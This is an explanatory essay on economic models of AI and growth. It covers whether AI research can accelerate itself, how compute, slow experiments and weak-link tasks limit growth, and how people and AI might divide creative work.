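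With compute and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if

$$\frac{g_E}{g_R} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{g_H}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

where $g_E$ is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_H$ is the rate at which the share of tasks only people can do shrinks, $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, human work holds everything up. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same compute is just spread over more work.

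Efficiency appears to be barely sufficient. Tadepalli's main estimate is that it grows 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows 2.4-fold. That gives 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort. This ratio may be too low. If better software explained the whole 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices that Roodman and Bye measured, it would be about 3. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper and when sellers compete, so 3 is probably too high.

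Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. This time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. Tadepalli uses the spread of human completion times across METR's 96 tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that AI can't yet do. By these estimates, software progress alone shrinks the human share of AI research by about 69 percent a year, when about 28 percent would be enough.

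Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on the chosen input ranges as well as the evidence. A more informative result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations. Progress kept accelerating in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

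The comfortable margin for capability depends on a pattern in METR's tasks also holding for research projects that may take months or years. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates only about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the human share shrinks by 37 percent a year. That would still be enough at an elasticity of 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption. If research tasks could not replace one another at all, however, the human share would have to shrink by 58 percent a year, and capability would fall well short.

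Cunningham and colleagues instead compare successive AI models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that, with a return to research of 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by 15 percent. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, which works out to about 9 percent per point over the preceding models. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, but that the benefit of each additional point is increasing.

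They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though this depends heavily on the return to research. If that return were 1.9, the central estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and even the present loop might exceed it.

AI research could also speed up without much effect on GDP. The loop depends only on AI getting better at improving AI, and that skill may not help it run a hotel or build a bridge. Even within AI research, the gains may be limited to some parts of the work. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute and AI improves only one of them, the total compute needed can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary spurts of growth.

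### Compute for experiments and time for training

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers. But chips that are running AI researchers can't also run their experiments. If 20 million researchers had to share the compute that a few thousand use now, each would have a tiny fraction of what a researcher has today.

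The compute needed for experiments could prevent an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu in which such an explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. More efficient algorithms don't solve this on their own, because they improve the experiments and the training runs by the same proportion. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already use some small experiments to predict how larger models will behave, and millions of AI researchers might find better ways to do this. But small experiments may miss effects that appear only in very large models.

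There is also evidence that many past improvements in algorithms worked best with large amounts of compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$, after which a company needs more chips to make any further progress. Estimates of $r$ from years of rapidly growing compute would then be far too optimistic about a period of fixed compute. However, companies may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected to have more chips every year. Researchers who knew that compute was fixed would look for different ones.

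Even with enough chips, training takes time. In a 1985 model that Ord describes, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff assumed that AI took over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, and so on. Computers would become infinitely fast after four years. Ord shows that this kind of singularity happens only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Real training runs can take three months or more, and companies can shorten them but can't reduce the time to zero.

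A minimum time for each round rules out a singularity, but progress could still be very fast. If each round took three months and the four rounds in a year multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, AI would be 1,024 times as efficient by the end of the year. The six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues can therefore reasonably be read as the time by which their model stops describing reality, possibly after a period of extraordinary growth.

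### Research in the physical world

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in June 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu considered how much AI would speed up research and economic growth. They assumed AI that can do most or all human tasks, and defined explosive growth as at least ten times the rate of the past century for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, while Clancy, an economist, put it at 10 to 20 percent.

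Clancy explained steady growth with a simple version of the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Inventing new technology involves many tasks, all of them necessary. Each year machines automate 1 percent of the tasks, which frees people to work on the rest, but each remaining task also takes 1 percent more hours. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2 percent. If machines instead automated 10 percent of the remaining tasks every year, growth would pass 10 percent after about 20 years and climb towards about 21 percent, assuming that tasks get harder in step with progress. AI would therefore have to automate research faster than the historical pace to raise growth, and at ten times that pace, growth could eventually meet the definition of explosive growth.

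Clancy doubts that automation will go that fast, largely because so much research takes place outside computers. Scientists have to wait for diseases to progress, crops to grow and rockets to be built and launched, and drug companies have to run clinical trials before they can sell a new drug. Suppose a project takes ten years, four for thinking and six for waiting on experiments. Even if AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would still take six years, so research would be only 1.7 times as fast.

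Besiroglu replied that the waiting could shrink too. A company could launch a hundred rocket designs at nearly the same time instead of one a year. This would waste money, but a much richer economy could afford it. AI might also design more informative experiments, or replace some of them with simulations. If all this cut the six years of waiting to one, the project would take a tenth of the original time. Clancy called these possibilities speculative and argued that obstacles add up across industries, since data may be the problem in one, regulation in another and raw materials in a third. An industry without obstacles might progress explosively, but its products would become so cheap that they would hardly count in GDP.

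Parallel experiments seem most promising when researchers already know which options to try. They help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or when a single trial takes years, as it does for a drug meant to slow ageing. AI's recent progress has done little to settle how much these limits will slow research, because much of it came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to benefit from similarly rapid feedback, but note that biology may have to rely on slower and more expensive tests. At the end of the debate, Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 25 to 75 percent. Clancy still expected AI to raise growth, but didn't think economic models could predict by how much.

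## Tasks that stay slow and limit the whole economy

Clinical trials and other slow experiments limit how much AI can speed up research, and the rest of the economy has similar bottlenecks. Most goods and services depend on a mix of tasks, and machines usually speed up only some of them. The essential tasks that improve slowly are called weak links. Much of the gap between modest and explosive growth forecasts comes from disagreement about how long these tasks will need people.

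### Why a 100-million-fold gain in computing didn't raise growth

The economist Michael Kremer developed a model of weak links in 1993. According to Conversable Economist, it was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because its rubber seals had turned brittle in the cold. Better engines would not have saved it. Most failures are less severe, but a company that designs a brilliant phone still has to manufacture, market and sell it.

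Jones uses computing to show how much slow tasks can limit productivity. An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but Jones points out that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

As some things get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever stays expensive. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. For example, an economy might spend half its income on factory goods and half on care, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them and no change in care productivity. When factory productivity doubles, total output rises by 36 percent, and the share of spending on factory goods falls from 50 to 38 percent. Once factories are 100 times as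 productive as at the start, that share is 4 percent, and doubling their productivity again raises total output by 2 percent.

Something similar seems to have happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that computers' share of American business income was about 3.7 percent before the dot-com boom and 4.3 percent at its height, but only 3.0 percent in recent years. Firms bought vastly more computing power, but its price fell faster than the quantity rose. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its share should have grown. The figures come from data published in 2024, so they miss most of the boom in AI data centres. If the share has risen since, computers may be taking over new tasks faster than they are getting cheaper at the old ones.

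Weak links may also explain the puzzle, raised in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, of why two centuries of automation left growth and capital's share of income roughly constant. When a machine takes over a task, income shifts from workers to the machine's owners. As machines get cheaper at tasks they already do, spending on those tasks falls and income shifts back to workers. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later showed that the two effects can balance, so that growth stays steady long before automation is complete. In this research, growth becomes explosive only if machines take over all or nearly all tasks.

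### What infinite productivity in some tasks is worth

Suppose AI made certain tasks infinitely productive overnight and left everything else alone. Jones and Tonetti derive the gain from the share of income that those tasks earn today. They divide the economy into tasks that AI transforms, with output $Y_1$, and all other tasks, with output $Y_0$:

$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = \alpha_0 Y_0^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \alpha_1 Y_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

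Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are constants. In a competitive market, each term on the right divided by the left-hand side equals the share of income going to that group of tasks. If the transformed tasks' share is $s$, the other tasks' share is $1-s$, so the first term equals $(1-s)\,Y^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$.

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent is negative. As $Y_1$ goes to infinity, the second term therefore shrinks to zero and only the first remains:

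$$Y_{\text{new}}^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = (1-s)\,Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The table shows the formula's results for software, mental work, and nearly everything, with output given as a multiple of its present level. Jones and Tonetti take mental work to be half of all labour, or a third of the economy.

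| Tasks made infinitely productive | $\sigma$ = 0.3 | $\sigma$ = 0.5 | $\sigma$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Mental work (33%) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but 5% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive mental work would make the economy only 19 percent larger. Doubling the amount of mental work would already raise output by 14 percent, and a tenfold increase would raise it by nearly 19 percent. So at this elasticity, an AI far cleverer than any person would add little to output unless it also helped with the remaining tasks, for instance by designing better robots.

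The result depends heavily on $\sigma$, which is hard to measure. Most studies estimate how easily machines replace workers overall. That includes moving tasks from people to machines, so their estimates are an upper limit on $\sigma$. A review of many studies found a value of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use, while more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. If $\sigma$ is 0.7, infinitely productive mental work would make the economy 2.6 times as large.

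The formula also leaves out what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. If all the accountants and programmers moved into manual work and did it as well as those already there, the number of manual workers would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would then rise by 48 percent instead of 19, even without more machinery. Retraining on that scale would take years, and many people would never be as good at the new work, so the gain probably lies between the two figures.

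Jones's published essay also gives a gain of 19 percent, but there mental labour makes up half of the economy's inputs instead of a third. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent only if the elasticity is 0.2. At 0.3, the gain would be 35 percent.

### How much past growth came from automation

To find out how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that firms use whichever is cheaper for each task, people or machines. A firm switches when a machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task while people mostly don't.

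Their equation for TFP growth is, in simplified notation,

$$g_{\text{TFP}} = (z + h) + s_K\,(m - h)$$

where $h$ is the yearly rate at which people get better at their tasks, $m$ is the rate for machines, $z$ covers everything else, such as better management, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income. In American private business, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital earned 35 percent of income on average.

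To separate the two parts, Jones and Tonetti start with the 2.3 percent annual growth in output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income. They estimate that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which let people concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, this concentration accounts for $1.7/(1-0.3)$, or 2.4 points, of the growth. That leaves about −0.1 for $z + h$, which means people hardly got better at individual tasks. For TFP to have grown as it did, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

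These figures already exclude the gains from more education, so they are less harsh on people than they may sound. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing a college graduate today with one from 1950, both without a computer. Today's graduate would probably not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays.

They then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point lower, a loss of 87 percent. The Baumol effect explains the loss, because by 2023 the machines' tasks would have become so cheap that capital earned almost no share of income, instead of 42 percent, and further improvement in machines would hardly have mattered. The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as quickly without being put to new uses, but they might well have improved more slowly,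 since companies would have had less reason to invest in them.

The same exercise gives smaller losses for individual industries. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed half of TFP growth in retail and software and a fifth in computer manufacturing. Freezing it in 1950 would have removed 28 percent in agriculture. The losses are smaller partly because the effect had only 30 years to build up in most of these industries.

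### ChatGPT as a source of historical data

No official statistics show which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. The tool first listed 100 or more essential tasks for each industry that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in different years. For private business as a whole, the average estimated level of automation rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

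In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. The instructions for the car industry ask ChatGPT to consider what fraction of *farms* had automated each task, presumably an error left over from the version for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times, which would show how much the answers vary but wouldn't reveal errors that ChatGPT makes consistently.

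They also tested other assumptions. The figures in the table are lower bounds for private business.

| Assumption | How much faster machines improved than people | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.1 | 2.2 points a year | 57% |
| Elasticity of 0.3 (main case) | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 6.2 points | 134% |
| Elasticity of 0.3, half as much automation | 0.1 points | not reported |

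A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The last row matters most because if ChatGPT overestimated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the machines' advantage over people almost disappears, and the method could guarantee a loss of only a few percent. So the 87 percent depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody has checked against historical records. The claim that growth needs machines to take on new tasks is better supported, because it follows from any elasticity well below 1 and fits the falling income share of computers.

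### Simulations of the next century

Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to simulate the future. New ideas make machines better, which leads firms to automate more tasks. Output rises, and a fixed share of it pays for research that produces more ideas. They run the simulation with one set of numbers that continues the trend in American private business since 1950, and another in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in computer manufacturing.

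According to the draft of March 2026, if past trends continue, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. If change happens at the computer industry's pace, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

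The simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so the economy has already fallen behind it. It makes more sense to read the 2060 date as roughly 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve as quickly as the simulation assumes.

For each pace, Jones and Tonetti consider three endings. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at those tasks. In the third case, the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. On past trends, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so data from the next few decades might not show which one the economy is on.

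Whether growth explodes in the third case depends on the strength of the loop, $\Phi$. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

$$\Phi \approx \frac{h + x/(1-\sigma)}{g_Y}$$

where $x$ is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and $g_Y$ is the economy's initial growth rate, about 3 percent including population growth. If $\Phi$ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Their full calculation gives 0.95 on past trends and 2.06 at the computer industry's pace. Even a value of 0.95 implies that growth per person would eventually reach 19 percent a year, but the economy would take centuries to get close.

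The value of $\Phi$ for past trends is too close to 1 to show whether growth would eventually explode. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the approximation gives 1.3, and growth would explode. In the January draft, $\Phi$ was above 1 even on past trends. Projections for the next few decades changed much less between versions. The projected gain in income by 2060 was 19 percent in January, 13 percent in March and 15 percent in slides that Jones presented in May. The faster scenario changed more, with projected growth in 2040 rising from nearly 10 percent in March to 13 percent in May. Jones and Tonetti released another version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026 and kept the subtitle *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*.

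### Objections to the slow timetable

Potlogea and Ho (2025) concluded nearly the opposite in *AI and explosive growth redux*, calling Baumol effects "overrated". They used GATE, Epoch AI's model of the world economy, in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. They found that world growth could exceed 20 percent a year once AI had automated just 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it had automated 50 to 70 percent.

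GATE also includes weak links, but they limit output less because its main setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. If AI made tasks earning 30 percent of income infinitely productive, the formula above gives a gain of 73 percent at GATE's elasticity and 17 percent at 0.3. Even the larger gain would sustain 20 percent growth for only three years. Growth could continue at that rate only if AI then took over more tasks or displaced workers moved into the remaining ones. GATE's growth rates are therefore high largely because automation in the model is so fast.

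Potlogea and Ho also tested GATE with three changes meant to slow growth. They assumed that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors doubt AI will ever automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three changes, growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on any one of these assumptions. But GATE also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and its main simulation had growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. The model leaves out the robots that manual tasks would need and the time firms take to adopt new technology. GATE shows that weak links need not prevent rapid growth if automation is fast enough, as Davidson and colleagues also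 found for research, but it does not reliably predict how fast automation will be.

One of Coey's objections to Jones and Tonetti's model, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), is that it assumes each new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion. Companies would instead aim their research at the bottlenecks, because they could earn the most there. The Baumol effect strengthens this incentive. If 5 percent of tasks came to absorb most of the world's spending, that spending would be the potential market for a company that could automate them.

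*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, describes one way this could work. In their model, machines learn from data that firms gather by using them. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms put more machines into the tasks where machines are least productive, so those tasks also generate more data. Machines at the edge of automation then improve as fast as the rest, and automation outpaces the Baumol effect. But firms can't gather much data on a task until machines are usable for it. For decades, hospitals and builders have had good reasons to save labour, so a strong incentive is not always enough to automate a task.

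Coey also objects that the model has only one kind of idea, so AI can't specifically get better at improving AI. The model also assumes that research uses the same mix of goods and services as everything else. In the model, a shortage of kindergarten teachers therefore slows research as much as it slows the rest of the economy, although an AI laboratory needs very few of them. Modeling research separately could make predicted growth considerably faster, especially if AI can do most research tasks while people still do most nursing.

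Coey also suggests two changes to Jones and Tonetti's model. The first is to add digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment. They would help only with tasks that AI can do, so they would not remove the weak links on their own. The second is to let people use AI as a tool, as they often do, rather than have either a person or a machine do each task. If an electrician with an AI assistant could rewire a house in half the time, the weak link would improve without anyone automating it. Coey has not built a model with these changes, so the size of their combined effect is unknown.

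Peter McCluskey, who blogs at Bayesian Investor, accepts much of the model but rejects its timetable. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will need to do some tasks for at least several decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks weak links such as energy would remain after that, but would mostly be unrelated to human labour, so the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter much.

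McCluskey is right that the timetable in the model comes from past automation. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much general-purpose work. If a single system can learn most jobs, it could automate the remaining tasks together instead of one at a time. But McCluskey's own timetable assumes that the trend in METR's tests, which mostly cover software, will continue and also apply to physical work. Jones's examples suggest more caution. Self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by the American military in 2005, and more than 20 years later they are still spreading. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because the job involves much more than reading scans.

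Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years. They regard 4 to 5 percent, more than twice the usual rate, as a more reasonable baseline, and note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario. Their baseline falls between Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, which put growth in 2040 at a little over 2 percent if past trends continue and nearly 10 percent at the computer industry's pace.

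### Services that people want from other people

Some weak links could remain even if machines became better than people at everything. Jones and Tonetti list professional sport among the tasks that people may keep doing, and Jones suggests that people may choose to value art and music made by other people. A robot that runs faster than any human doesn't replace a sprinter, because the audience wants to see a person win. More research can't remove this kind of limit as it might remove the need for electricians.

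McCluskey doubts that these services matter for growth, since companies can build factories and rockets without them. That seems right for industrial output, but GDP includes everything people pay for, so the Baumol effect can still slow measured growth.

Suppose people initially spend 5 percent of their income on services they want from other people, and the elasticity of substitution between those services and machine-made goods is 0.5. Output of the goods grows by 30 percent a year and output of the services by 0.5 percent.

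| Year | Share of spending on human services | Growth over the next year | Size of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 28% | 1 |
| 10 | 41% | 16% | 8.6 |
| 20 | 90% | 3% | 20 |
| 30 | 99% | 0.7% | 23 |

Growth eventually falls below today's rate even though factories are still expanding by 30 percent a year, but by then the economy is more than 20 times its original size. The limit on output would be higher if people who lost other jobs moved into human services. At 5 percent of spending, these services use at most about a thirteenth of all labour today. If everyone worked in them, the limit would rise from about 20 times today's output to roughly 270 times.

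It is uncertain how strong this preference is and how long it will last. Chess fans still follow human champions decades after computers became stronger, but cinema audiences quickly accepted recorded sound in place of the live musicians who accompanied silent films. People may feel differently about teachers or therapists than about athletes, and children who grow up with AI may not share their parents' tastes. A preference for human services would do little to slow research, because a patient who wants a human nurse probably doesn't mind if an AI discovered the drug.

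## How people and AI would divide creative work

Most of these growth models assign each task to either a person or a machine, but research tasks can rarely be divided so clearly. A chemist might ask an AI system for promising compounds, test a few in the laboratory and then ask again, so that both contribute to the discovery. Such collaboration can raise growth for as long as people contribute something that AI lacks. How long that lasts depends on what remains scarce once AI is abundant, which might be time to test ideas, people to supervise the work, or computing power.

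### More combinations than anyone can test

Many inventions combine things that already exist. Thomas Edison described his electric lighting network as a combination of the light bulb and gas companies' distribution system. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compared research to cross-pollinating plants at an agricultural station, where each new variety can become a parent of others. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by a shortage of possible new ideas than by our capacity to make them usable.

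If an invention can include or leave out each of $n$ ingredients, there are $2^n$ possible combinations, so each added ingredient doubles the number. Ten ingredients give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give about a billion. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, notes that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than the universe has atoms.

Suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 combinations of thirty ingredients a year, and one combination in 10,000 is useful. Testing at random, it would make one discovery every ten years. Suppose an AI system then picks out the most promising 1 percent of combinations, and half of all the useful ones are among them. One in 200 of the selected combinations is then useful, so the same staff would make five discoveries a year, 50 times as many.

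An AI that only proposed more combinations would add nothing, because the laboratory already has enough to test for a million years. Better ranking would increase discoveries until all 1,000 tests a year succeeded. After that, the laboratory could make more discoveries only by running more tests. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2024) likewise finds that better predictions make success more likely and searches shorter, but that some of the gains may depend on heavy investment in testing.

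To see what this could do to growth, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, put combinations into the idea production function. Each researcher has access to $A^{\phi}$ of the $A$ ideas that exist, and $L$ researchers produce new ideas at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \beta L^{\lambda}\,\frac{Z^{\theta}-1}{\theta}, \qquad Z = 2^{A^{\phi}}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of combinations within one researcher's reach, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\theta$ measures how well researchers can find the useful ones as the number grows. When $\theta$ falls to zero, the equation becomes Jones's idea production function. The table shows how fast knowledge grows if the number of researchers stays the same, with $\phi = 0.5$ and $\beta L^{\lambda} = 1$.

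| Existing ideas | $\theta$ near 0 | $\theta$ = 0.1 | $\theta$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 10% | 15% |
| 400 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 19% |
| 1,600 | 1.7% | 9.4% | 80% |

If AI could hold $\theta$ at any fixed level above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search technology, which returns $\theta$ to zero. AI then speeds up growth for a time but leaves the long-run rate unchanged. Tools that give each researcher access to more of what is already known would raise $\phi$, and therefore the long-run rate.

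Nobody has measured how quickly $\theta$ would fall, so the model can't show how long the faster growth would last. The model also requires $\phi$ to lie between 0 and 1, which is more optimistic than the value of about −2 that fits historical US data.

A person who knows ten ideas and an AI that knows ten others can each form 1,024 combinations, but together they can form more than a million. If the AI also knows the person's ten ideas, it can form all of those combinations alone. So a human partner adds combinations only by knowing something the AI doesn't, such as how a particular instrument malfunctions.

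People may also be better at choosing which results to pursue. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat human judgement as essential for tasks such as weighing trade-offs and finding the most likely explanation for incomplete evidence. That may be true when AI is a research tool, but AGI could by definition do these tasks too.

### Why firms might settle for nearby ideas

Combining ideas from distant fields is harder than combining similar ones, but success can open a new field, as when physicists applied their methods to financial markets. AI should help most with distant combinations, because it can draw on fields that a firm's researchers don't know. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) ask whether this help would lead firms to attempt more ambitious research.

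In this model, each successful firm earns monopoly profits until a rival's invention replaces its own, and AI helps the rivals too. If investors discount future profits by 5 percent a year and the chance of replacement is 10 percent a year, an invention is worth 6.7 years of profit. If the chance of replacement rises to 30 percent, the invention is worth 2.9 years of profit. An invention that combines distant ideas is especially likely to be replaced, because it gives rivals a new field to work in.

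In the main simulation, firms pursue more distant ideas as AI takes on more research tasks, until it does about 80 percent of them. Beyond that point, firms turn to less distant ideas, but knowledge still grows faster because discoveries become more frequent. In another simulation, distant discoveries are more valuable but create more opportunities for rivals, and additional firms interfere with one another less. In that case, firms start turning to less distant ideas when AI does about 25 percent of the tasks, and growth starts to slow at about 70 percent.

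Changing three parameters moves the turning point from 80 to 25 percent, so neither figure is a forecast. The retreat from distant ideas also depends on the assumption that distant discoveries help rivals more than nearby ones do. Without that assumption, Bazzichi and colleagues find that more automation would always lead firms to more distant ideas.

They also find that firms' research is more cautious than is best for society unless a typical discovery raises the stock of knowledge by more than 172 percent, which would be extraordinary. Firms count the profits they would lose to later inventors but not the benefits those inventors would bring to everyone else.

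### Routine workers and geniuses

If AI can do research on its own, people and AI systems may work on different questions instead of sharing them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, model how a manager would assign the questions. Everyone knows the answer to one question, and every other question lies at some distance $d$ from it, up to 0.5. Routine workers, such as paralegals who apply precedent, extrapolate from the known answer. Geniuses, such as lawyers who develop new legal theories, work out an exact answer, but at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. The value of an answer is

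$$V_{\text{routine}} = 1 - \frac{d}{q}, \qquad V_{\text{genius}} = 1 - \eta d^2$$

where $q$ is the distance at which extrapolation becomes worthless and $\eta$ measures how costly it is to create new knowledge. AI geniuses work like human ones, but with a cost $\eta_{AI}$ at least as high. Human geniuses are scarce, whereas the supply of AI geniuses is unlimited. The table uses $q = 0.25$, $\eta = 1$ and $\eta_{AI} = 2$.

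| Distance of the question | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Before AI, human geniuses add the most value on questions at a distance of about 0.25, where routine workers fail but new knowledge is still fairly easy to create. Once AI geniuses can answer every question, human geniuses move to the most distant ones, because their advantage over AI, $(\eta_{AI}-\eta)d^2$, is greatest there. Routine workers keep their questions until managers reorganise the work, then lose them all if $\eta_{AI}$ is at most $1/q^2$. Given the other assumptions, any AI that can usefully answer even the most distant questions meets this condition.

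Human geniuses keep their work, but they add much less to the total value of answers. Suppose there are enough of them to answer a tenth of all questions. Before AI, they raise the total by 37 percent. Once AI geniuses can answer every question, they raise it by only 2.7 percent, or by 0.25 percent if $\eta_{AI}$ falls to 1.1. The total is about two and a half times as high as before AI, and almost all of the increase comes from AI.

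The prediction that people will work at the frontier depends on the assumption that AI is never more efficient than human geniuses. If it became more efficient, people would be at their greatest disadvantage on the most distant questions. The model also gives each question to a single worker, so it leaves out collaboration. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people and AI working together may achieve more than either alone.

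### AI that needs a supervisor

Commenting on that model in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) argues that people's role depends on whether AI can solve a problem without them and on what is scarce. Garicano builds on work by Ide and Talamàs, in which each person can solve some of the problems they meet and pass the rest to a more knowledgeable person or AI.

| Situation | What is scarce | What people do |
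|---|---|---|
| Too little compute for all the valuable problems | Compute | Everyone works. AI helps those who know less than it does, and those who know more solve what it can't. |
| Plenty of compute, but every problem needs a person | Human time | Everyone works with AI, all income goes to labour, and pay becomes more equal. |
| Plenty of compute, and AI can work alone | Problems ready for AI to attempt | People who know less than AI lose their jobs. Others solve what it can't. |

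If every problem needs a person, people and AI will keep working together, but their partnership may not keep speeding up growth. Suppose someone can solve 60 percent of problems alone and 95 percent with AI. Output rises by 58 percent, and even a perfect AI could raise it by only another 5 percent. After that, growth depends on how many problems each person can handle. If the time each problem needs from a person fell by 20 percent a year, output would grow by 25 percent a year, with people still involved in every problem. A rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis would therefore slow growth much more if approval took an hour than if it took a minute.

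AI that can work alone could run out of suitable problems. Before an AI can attempt a task, someone has to specify it, supply the data, and arrange for somebody to check the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth $1, AI solves 80 percent of those it attempts, and preparing each one costs 30 cents. An attempt is then worth 80 cents on average, so firms would keep preparing problems until they had used all the available compute, which would earn the remaining 50 cents per problem. If preparation cost 90 cents, firms would stop preparing new problems and some compute would go unused.

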